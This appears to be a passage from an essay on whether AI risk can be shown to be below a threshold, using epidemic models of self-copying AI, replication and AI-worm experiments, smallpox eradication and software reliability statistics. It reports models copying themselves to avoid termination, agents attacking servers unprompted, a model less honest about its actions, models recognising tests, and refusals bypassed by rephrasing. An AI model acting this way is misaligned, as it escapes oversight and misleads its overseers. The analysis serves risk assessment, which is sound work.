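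For an uneven network, let P(k) be the share of computers with k links, and let ⟨k⟩ be the average number of links. An infection that follows a random link is more likely to reach a well-connected computer, since more links lead there. The chance of reaching a computer with k links is k × P(k) / ⟨k⟩. The average number of links on the computers it reaches is therefore the sum of k² × P(k) / ⟨k⟩ over all values of k, which equals ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. This gives:

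R = λ × ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

critical spreading rate = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Suppose 90% of computers have 2 links and 10% have 22. The average is still 4, but the average of the squares is 52, so the critical rate falls from 0.25 to 4/52, or about 0.077. An infection now needs less than a third of the previous spreading rate to persist.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied the extreme case of this. In a scale-free network, the share of computers with k links falls roughly as k^−γ, where γ is usually between 2 and 3, which is slow enough that some computers have enormous numbers of links. As the network grows, the average number of links levels off, but the average of its square keeps rising, so the critical rate falls towards zero. On an infinitely large network of this kind, any infection could persist, however slowly it spread.

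The two physicists wanted to explain why some computer viruses survive for so long while infecting so few computers. They analysed records of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the survivors had a typical lifetime of about 14 months for two of the three main kinds of virus and about 7 months for the third, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Yet the survivors often infected only one computer in a thousand or fewer. If all computers had equal numbers of links, a virus could stay that rare only if its spreading rate was within about 0.1% of the critical point, and it would be very strange for every surviving virus to be that close.

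An uneven network explains both facts. For a standard kind of scale-free network, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the share of infected computers is about

2 × e^(−1/(mλ))

where m is the smallest number of links that any computer has. With m = 3, a spreading rate of 0.05 leaves about 0.25% of computers infected, and a rate of 0.03 leaves about 3 in 100,000. The infection never quite goes away, but it stays rare.

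Whether people could tolerate an infection like that depends on what the infected computers do. A 0.25% infection rate among a billion computers is 2.5 million machines. People put up with old viruses at that level, but they might not tolerate 2.5 million machines running copies of an AI agent that could plan and work together.

Real networks are also finite. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, a 2005 review by Zhou, Fu and Wang, credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that a finite network has a critical point above zero. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a review by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, gives an approximate formula for it. With m = 3, the critical rate is about 0.057 if the busiest computer has 1,000 links, so an infection with a rate of 0.05 would die out. If the busiest computer has a million links, the critical rate is about 0.026 and the same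 infection would persist. For networks with γ near 2.5, the critical rate can be only a tenth of what it would be if the links were spread evenly.

Protecting the best-connected machines works much better. The table applies the formula for the critical rate to the example with 2 and 22 links.

| Network | Critical spreading rate |
|---|---|
| Every computer has 4 links | 0.25 |
| 90% have 2 links and 10% have 22 | 0.077 |
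| The same, with a random 10% protected | 0.085 |
| The same, with the best-connected 10% protected | 0.69 |

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found a similar contrast in simulations. At a spreading rate of 0.25, protecting the best-connected 16% of computers ended the infection, whereas protecting computers at random worked only if almost all of them were covered. They think this is why antivirus software, which individual owners used voluntarily, never eradicated viruses.

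Defenders may not know which computers have the most links. Zhou and colleagues describe a way around this, in which defenders pick computers at random and protect a random neighbour of each. A neighbour chosen this way tends to have more links than a computer chosen at random. In the example above, only 10% of computers have 22 links, but 55% of links lead to one of them.

These models of spread fit AI imperfectly. A program that tries internet addresses at random doesn't follow anyone's list of contacts, so protecting busy machines would slow it less. But a copy of an AI model needs hardware that can run it, and much of that hardware belongs to a few cloud companies with their own security staff. The models of spread also assume a fixed rate, but a program that learns from failed attempts could increase its rate.

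### What the replication experiments tested

Experiments on AI replication measure two things, whether a model can copy itself and whether it tries to without instructions.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran one of the first tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for operating a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. In ten trials, one model succeeded 50% of the time and the other 90%. Neither had to break into anything.

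The UK AI Security Institute split self-copying into parts, such as obtaining money, computers and a model's weights, and staying hidden. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models this way and found no credible threat yet, although the models could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. Later results have superseded that finding.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps of self-replication together for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. One set of instructions told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, so they copied an open model called Qwen instead.

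| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

A small Qwen model that runs on a single data-centre chip copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, the same model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, but describing the task differently could get around refusals.

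The researchers made the task easier in several ways. Each server had one simple weakness and no other defences. The instructions named the target, and the login details were in places where real companies rarely keep them. Each target had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that the result was more like "a worm with a planner attached" than a mind multiplying itself (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without help.

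The reproduction number, R, depends on how many servers a copy tries to spread to as well as how often it succeeds. Air and colleagues report that the larger Qwen model, working from a copy that an agent had already installed, made a further copy in 6% to 9% of runs. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would leave time for many attempts. A copy that found two equally weak servers a day would find 20 in ten days. At a 6% success rate, that gives an R of 1.2. How often a copy could find a suitable server therefore matters most, and the experiment didn't test that. The researchers think it is probably the main obstacle.

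In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested how far an AI worm would spread on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household devices. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Only machines with suitable chips ran the AI model, but the others sent queries to them, so the worm could also spread to devices too weak to run a model.

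Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carried a fixed list of weaknesses to attack, so defenders could stop them by repairing those weaknesses. This worm looked for whatever weaknesses each machine had. It read published warnings to exploit three that became public after the model's training had ended. A repair that would have protected a machine from an older worm may therefore close only one of several ways in.

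Guan and colleagues had deliberately given the machines common weaknesses, and no defenders were removing copies, so the 61.8% measures how far the worm spread unopposed. They also chose not to give it any means of hiding, which would have made it more dangerous outside the laboratory. They told the Canadian government before publishing and left some details out of the paper.

In October 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that a small model got a language model running on eight of nine types of cheap hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps for copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If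 small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026. They think the number of copies might then take days to double.

Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, a Romanian report, describes one model running across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model spread a different model to all eight available machines in four of five attempts.

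Experts disagree about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the study had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objects in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that breaking into the test machines was trivial. He also doubts that a model spread over several devices counts as self-replicating, because no single device holds a full copy. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he broadly expected this development, but closer to the summer of 2027.

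Bailey's point about divided models affects R, because a copy that needs 15 machines to run has to capture 15 more before it has reproduced. If each machine has an independent 5% chance of being switched off on a given day, all 15 stay on through the day only 46% of the time. A replicator would need spare machines and would have to notice failures and repair itself. Better models may manage that, but it is harder than copying a small file.

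Bailey thinks the right response is mostly ordinary security, such as repairing devices and using good passwords. When Mirai, a 2016 worm that infected routers and cameras, was spreading, internet providers warned customers with infected devices and limited their access to a short list of safe websites. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices. These measures lower R by shortening the life of each copy and reducing the number of machines open to infection, and they work whether or not the worm uses AI.

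It is much less clear whether models would spread without instructions. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers threatened to terminate agents that were running a service. DeepSeek-V3 copied itself in 90% of trials, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 20%, and two Llama models never did. By contrast, Air and colleagues report that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to.

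### Copies that nobody can recall

A model can become impossible to recall without copying itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have the files within days.

A stored file is harmless until somebody runs it, so R excludes it, but it can start a new outbreak at any time. Suppose defenders kept R at 0.5 and removed every running copy of a published model. Anyone with the file could start another outbreak the next day. Each new outbreak would average two copies in total, including the first. Defenders could keep the number of running copies low for decades and still be unable to say that outbreaks had ended for good.

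Developers can't rely on safety training to prevent this, because users can remove it from a published model with some further training. Canal told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

A model that can't be recalled can still become less dangerous, because the file stays the same while defences improve. WannaCry, for example, would achieve little today against patched computers. But a model can also become more dangerous when people write better software to support it. Guan and colleagues used a small open model of a kind that earlier researchers had thought too weak to spread. Their supporting software, which supplied technical facts the model lacked, made up for much of the weakness. A developer who tests a model before publishing it therefore has to allow for software that other people will write later.

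Keeping weights private only partly avoids this problem. A private model that escaped control could copy an open model onto other machines, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade experiment, without stealing its own weights.

### Whether copies would evolve beyond control

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, two writers on AI risk, make a stronger claim. They think that AI able to sustain itself would eventually drift beyond human control even if it began with good aims. They call this substrate-needs convergence, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

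1. Self-sufficient AI will keep repairing, replacing and copying its own parts.
2. The copies will vary, and some variations will help a part to last or spread.
3. Over time those variations will become more common, including ones with effects that nobody intended or noticed.
4. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
5. Machines need different conditions from people, so the world will slowly change to suit machines until people can't survive in it.

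The first premise describes something that doesn't exist yet. Current AI systems depend on people to make their chips, run power stations and replace broken parts. Copies that spread today would depend on that work too, and the ones people found useful might well spread furthest, as wheat and dogs have.

The premise about variation is less certain for software than for living things, because a computer can check a copied file against the original and reject it if a single digit differs. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for small language models to reproduce, including copying their own weights with random changes and training a new model on their own output. The models evolved, improving under selection and adapting to narrow niches. But selection also lowered their mutation rate, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its rate to zero.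 Hintze thinks this may limit how far such models evolve.

Defenders would eventually learn how to stop a line of copies that never changed, and lines that still varied could then replace it. Copies can also vary without any change to their weights. In Anthropic's study, copies of a model left notes for their successors, and the successors got better at setting up the model on new devices. People also create a great deal of variation when they release new models or adapt old ones, and they select the versions they like.

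So some variation and selection is likely, but it is hard to predict whether the result will be more or less harmful than the original, because selection favours whatever spreads. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years the most common strains killed a smaller share, because a rabbit that lived longer passed the virus to more rabbits. Those strains were still very deadly.

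The premise about control sets too high a standard. Controllers have to remove harmful variants faster than those variants spread, which doesn't require detecting every effect of every part. The human body does this with trillions of cells that divide and mutate, and it usually succeeds for decades, although many people eventually get cancer. Ellen and Landry could fairly reply that decades aren't enough, since their argument covers all future time. Their argument then becomes a claim that the hazard rate never falls far enough, and the replies to that claim apply here too.

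The argument does give defenders a reason to keep R well below 1. An outbreak that is certain to die out if the copies stay the same can still be dangerous, because it gives them time to change. Suppose 1 copy in 10,000 is a variant that can spread and take hold. At an R of 0.9, each escape produces ten copies on average, which gives it about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a variant. After 1,000 escapes, the chance is 63%. At an R of 0.5, each escape produces two copies on average, and the chance after 1,000 escapes is 18%.

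The last premise, that the world would become unlivable, holds only if all the others hold for a very long time and nobody reverses the trend. Ellen and Landry describe a way this could happen but don't show that it must.

### How smallpox was declared over

Smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, is the best example of a self-copying hazard that people have ended. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against it in 1967. Without vaccination, each case led to perhaps five others, so by the formula above, health workers vaccinating people at random would have had to protect about 80% of them. In many places they needed fewer vaccinations because they found each case and vaccinated the people around it, much as defenders can protect the neighbours of an infected computer.

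The last natural case of smallpox was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. Before declaring the disease eradicated, WHO required at least two years without a case and a search good enough to have found one. It sent international commissions to check, and offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a case that proved genuine. WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated at the World Health Assembly in May 1980.

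During the waiting period, in the summer of 1978, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox and died. She worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. Investigators never settled how the virus had reached Parker. The outbreak went no further, and WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Two official stocks remain, one in the United States and one in Russia.

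The 1980 declaration therefore meant that people had stopped catching smallpox from each other, though the virus still existed. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom near Washington, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Countries still accept the declaration because few people can obtain the virus, any new case would be easy to recognise, and a vaccine exists.

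Several features of smallpox made this possible. It infected only humans, so it couldn't persist in animals. Almost everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and people without symptoms rarely passed it on. One vaccine worked against every strain, and the virus changed too slowly to become resistant to it.

AI shares few of these features. A stored model leaves no visible sign, and a running one can look like ordinary business activity. Air and colleagues note that copying a model produces large file transfers and heavy use of chips, which defenders could look for, but many companies do both every day. No single fix protects against a program that looks for new weaknesses, and developers keep publishing new models. Investigators might be able to declare one outbreak over if they knew exactly which machines to check, but nobody knows how to do the search needed to declare that no copy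 of a published model will ever spread again.

A more modest goal than eradication would be to limit what the surviving copies can do, as happened with the Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009. Security companies and researchers blocked its channels for receiving instructions, but infected machines were still turning up more than a decade later, and no authority declared it eradicated. This was tolerable because the remaining copies could do little without new instructions. That might not be true of an AI agent that could choose its next step by itself.

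### Limits for microbes on spacecraft

Space agencies set numerical limits for a self-copying hazard before they had any record of accidents. Microbes from Earth might multiply on Mars and ruin the search for life there, and nobody could bring them back. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, proposed keeping the chance of contaminating Mars below 1 in 1,000 for the whole period of exploration. Few other industries limit cumulative risk in this way. If 100 missions shared the limit equally, each could have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

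To check a mission against the limit, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chance that each would survive the journey, escape from the spacecraft and grow on Mars. They could count microbes and measure how many died when heated, but they had no way to measure the chance of growth, and estimates of it differed by many factors of ten. In the 1980s COSPAR largely stopped asking for this calculation and set cleaning standards instead. An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, while one that looks for life has to be much cleaner.

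A spore count is easy to check, but it doesn't give the probability of contamination. AI capability tests have the same limitation, and COSPAR, like AI developers, settled for what it could measure. That was acceptable because contaminating Mars would probably harm science rather than people. For samples brought back to Earth, which could endanger people, a European expert panel recommended in 2012 that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle be below one in a million.

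The method also works only if everyone who launches a spacecraft follows it. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon with thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive harsh conditions. An American foundation had added them to the cargo without telling the company that ran the mission.

An AI developer that hasn't released a model is in a similar position to a space agency following planetary protection rules. The developer knows where the weights are and can physically limit how they leave. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte of data can leave the building each day, copying the model out would take almost three years. A developer could set a maximum probability of escape for each model, and outside inspectors could check the data limits, much as inspectors check whether a spacecraft is clean. These measures wouldn't cover what the model does for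 its users while it stays in the building, or what happens if the developer publishes it.

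## Whether anyone can show that risk is below the threshold

An acceptance threshold is a probability, which no instrument measures directly the way an inspector can count spores or measure how much data leaves a building. Suppose people agreed that an AI system may cause a catastrophe at most once in a billion hours of use, the figure aviation regulators apply to catastrophic failures of an airliner. The developer would need evidence that its system met this limit. It could run the system for a long time and count the failures, or argue from how the system works and what surrounds it.

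### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a run becomes surprising, and they usually count anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 100 trials. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up a failure.

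To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, the tester therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure:

3,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours per year ≈ 340,000 years

Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate the required hours. If one of them failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A system that met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or about 114 years with 10,000 units.

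Programmers fix each fault they find, so the program improves, and they can try to predict its future reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

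*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software reliability improves much more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

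A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit on how bad that fault might be, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time again before they can be confident in it. Littlewood and Strigini considered several other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that even combined, these could not establish reliability this high for complex software.

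They didn't think the target itself was absurd. A failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement for one of the many systems on board. People can therefore have good reasons to set a limit that nobody can test.

Aviation deals with this by treating software separately. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion limit excluded software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the drafters of a software standard, who explained that they gave no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because the available methods didn't produce trustworthy results. Certifiers instead check how the manufacturer wrote, reviewed and tested the code. The accident record later shows whether these checks were good enough.

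A rule that risk must be measured before anyone can declare it below a threshold would have grounded every modern airliner. Regulators could be less strict with aircraft because people can learn from a crash, whereas nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

Testing can show that software meets less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, because a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk further. Showing that a reactor's shutdown program fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or weeks to months of testing if each test lasts a few minutes.

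### Why AI models are harder to test

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of tests at once. Butler and Finelli found that software can be tested even against very strict targets if it receives few inputs and testers can try each one quickly. A system that gets one input a day in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A large AI company could simulate three billion short conversations and look for a particular kind of bad answer. If it found none, it could put the rate of such answers below one in a billion for similar conversations.

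Real users may not hold conversations like the ones used in testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a test predicts reliability only if its inputs represent those in actual use, and that nobody knew how to carry a result from one environment to another. Software that handles inputs 19 and 21 can still fail on input 20, whereas a bridge that holds a 20-tonne lorry will also hold a 19-tonne one. Some users also search deliberately for inputs that an AI model's developer missed.

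Testing how a model would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize power or escape is especially hard, because the developer can only imitate that opportunity and the model may recognise the imitation. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models records of conversations and tasks, and asked which came from tests. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

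Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 of every 100 real situations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its developer will see misbehaviour in only 1 test in 10,000. Running more tests would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 1 in 100.

New versions add to the difficulty. Counting one model's clean record towards the next means assuming that the next is at least as safe, and sometimes it isn't. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking for permission. The tests revealed the problem before release, but years of good behaviour by the earlier model would not have ruled it out.

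Reactor engineers estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American engineers used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, and an event tree traces what could follow from an initial failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of these methods.

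In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary after reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. Five large power reactors, three of them at Fukushima, have had severe core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which exceeds the American limit of one per 10,000, though the three at Fukushima had a common cause and Chernobyl's design would never have received an American licence.

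Jackson and colleagues think these methods fit AI poorly without major changes, because they assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. A language model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its answers can look right when they are wrong. In one adaptation they describe, assessors work through a model's capabilities and the harms each could contribute to, then give broad risk bands and state their assumptions. Such bands convey the uncertainty better than a precise figure, but a band may be too wide to show which side of a threshold the risk is on. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on what that is.

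### When the argument may be wrong

A developer might still have a convincing argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg asked in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how much such an argument can prove if it might contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

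Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were flawed:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is about a thousand times higher than claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A better calculation that put the risk at one in a trillion would barely change the total. To lower the total, people have to make a flaw less likely or find independent reasons to think that the danger would be small even if the argument failed.

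The table gives the total risk for other values, with the argument always claiming one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk would then be 1 in 1,000 | Total if the risk would then be 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A scientific argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or someone miscalculates. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun was probably less than 100 million years old, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Capable people made both errors, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would be good for a long argument about a new technology.

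The formula is easy to misuse because its result depends on an estimate of the risk if the safety argument is flawed. That risk may be tiny, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone could use the formula to get an alarming probability that a new kind of kettle will destroy the world by guessing a high risk if the proof of its safety is mistaken, but he would need a reason for that guess. With highly capable AI, many researchers have such reasons and would put the risk given a flaw far above 1 in 1,000, so a developer's safety argument would have to be very reliable.

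### The atmosphere and the colliders

Physicists have faced this problem with real experiments. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, which would release more heat and set fire to the whole atmosphere. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction couldn't release energy faster than the air would lose it. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945.

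Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability, because the calculation showed the reaction to be impossible. In the formula's terms, Bethe was talking about the risk if the argument was sound. If the risk given a flaw had been 1 in 100, the chance of a flaw would have had to be below 3 in 10,000 to meet Compton's limit.

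Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a report the year after Trinity. They allowed generous margins but recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They were right about the atmosphere, but nine years after Trinity, American weapon designers calculating the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

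Particle colliders raised similar fears. Before physicists started a collider near New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people worried that the collisions might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Reviewers answered mainly by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any collider produces, without destroying either.

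Critics of this argument pointed out that anything a cosmic ray creates on hitting the Earth would be moving so fast that it might fly straight through, while a black hole from a collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered most of this objection in 2008. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even fast-moving black holes of the dangerous kinds, yet astronomers can see many that are extremely old. Physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once. Nobody had observed this, but the argument from dense stars didn't depend on it.

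Adding a second argument of this kind lowers the total risk estimate more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, the total is back to about 1 in a billion. Two arguments by physicists who share a theory may not be fully independent, so the real reduction may be smaller.

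The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record its destruction. The survival of the Moon and the dense stars doesn't have this problem, since people on Earth could have seen them destroyed. Many years without an AI catastrophe would have the same weakness as the Earth's survival, at least for catastrophes that would kill everyone.

Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which is evidence that similar collisions in particle accelerators are safe. There is no comparable natural record for superintelligent machines. The theory is also poor. Nobody has equations that predict from a model's training what goals it will have or what it will do, whereas Bethe had tested equations for how hot gas loses energy when he assessed whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

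### What undecidability proves

Some writers think mathematics has already settled the matter in the negative. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof that nobody can write a program to determine, for every possible AI, whether it will harm people. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, summarises their reasoning, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody had a checker that could take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program would harm people.
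2. Take any harmless program and attach a harmful action to the end of it, so that the new program does harm only if the original one finishes.
3. The checker could then tell whether the original program would finish or run for ever.
4. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, a result that computer scientists call the undecidability of the halting problem.
5. So no such checker can exist.

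The proof is sound, and it rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular AI is unsafe, or that nobody could verify a particular AI. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. A checker that can answer "don't know" as well as "safe" or "unsafe" also wouldn't contradict Turing's result. Developers could then run only the systems it classifies as safe and rewrite or abandon the rest, as long as they could find useful systems that it can classify as safe.

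The halting problem also assumes unlimited time and memory. If an operator limits a program to a million steps, the program will finish or be cut off by then. Checking every input that such a program might receive can still be far beyond any computer, but that is a practical difficulty that better design might reduce.

Haider, who thinks results like this one prove containment impossible, adds a difficulty with self-improvement. In her example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To build a more powerful Deep Thought 2.0, it would have to prove that 2.0's reasoning is reliable. But under a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger system, so an AI that needed certainty couldn't proceed. This is an obstacle to an unbroken chain of proofs from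 one generation to the next, but it doesn't rule out limited proofs, such as a proof that 2.0 can't write to a certain file, or evidence short of proof.

Haider's own conclusion is close to the risk managers' view. She recommends accepting approximate methods with a small error rate and working to reduce risk to manageable levels. The undecidability results don't limit how small that error rate can be.

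Nobody can verify large language models today, because they contain up to trillions of numbers that nobody designed individually, and there is no exact definition of harm to check them against.

### Asking less of the evidence

A safety case lets a developer combine tests, calculations and engineering into one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must set the threshold for acceptable risk before the argument can succeed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Because a safety case covers only a stated use, a developer can make safety easier to show by limiting that use. If a system fails once in a million hours and its licence allows only 1,000 hours of use, the total risk of failure is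 one in a thousand.

The most practical kind of safety case for AI has been the argument from inability, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 as showing that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A developer can make this argument without predicting the model's goals or how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved. The developer has to find a step that the catastrophe requires, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and show that the model can't do it. If the model fails all 300 attempts at an easier version of the task, its success rate on that version is probably below 1%.

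Tests can show that a model is unable to do a dangerous step only if the model tries its best and the testers give it tools as good as the ones a criminal would later build. Developers can no longer use this argument once models can do the step. Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers would then have to argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model could be trusted. By late 2026, OpenAI was relying mainly on safeguards during training. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning that models reliably do what people intend, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and watches them closely.

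Statisticians have also worked out what to claim when an expert is fairly sure but not certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and others took the most pessimistic reading of such a belief, and published the method as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Suppose an expert's doubt is x that a system's failure rate is below y. In the worst case the system always fails if she is wrong, so:

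chance of failure ≤ x + y − xy

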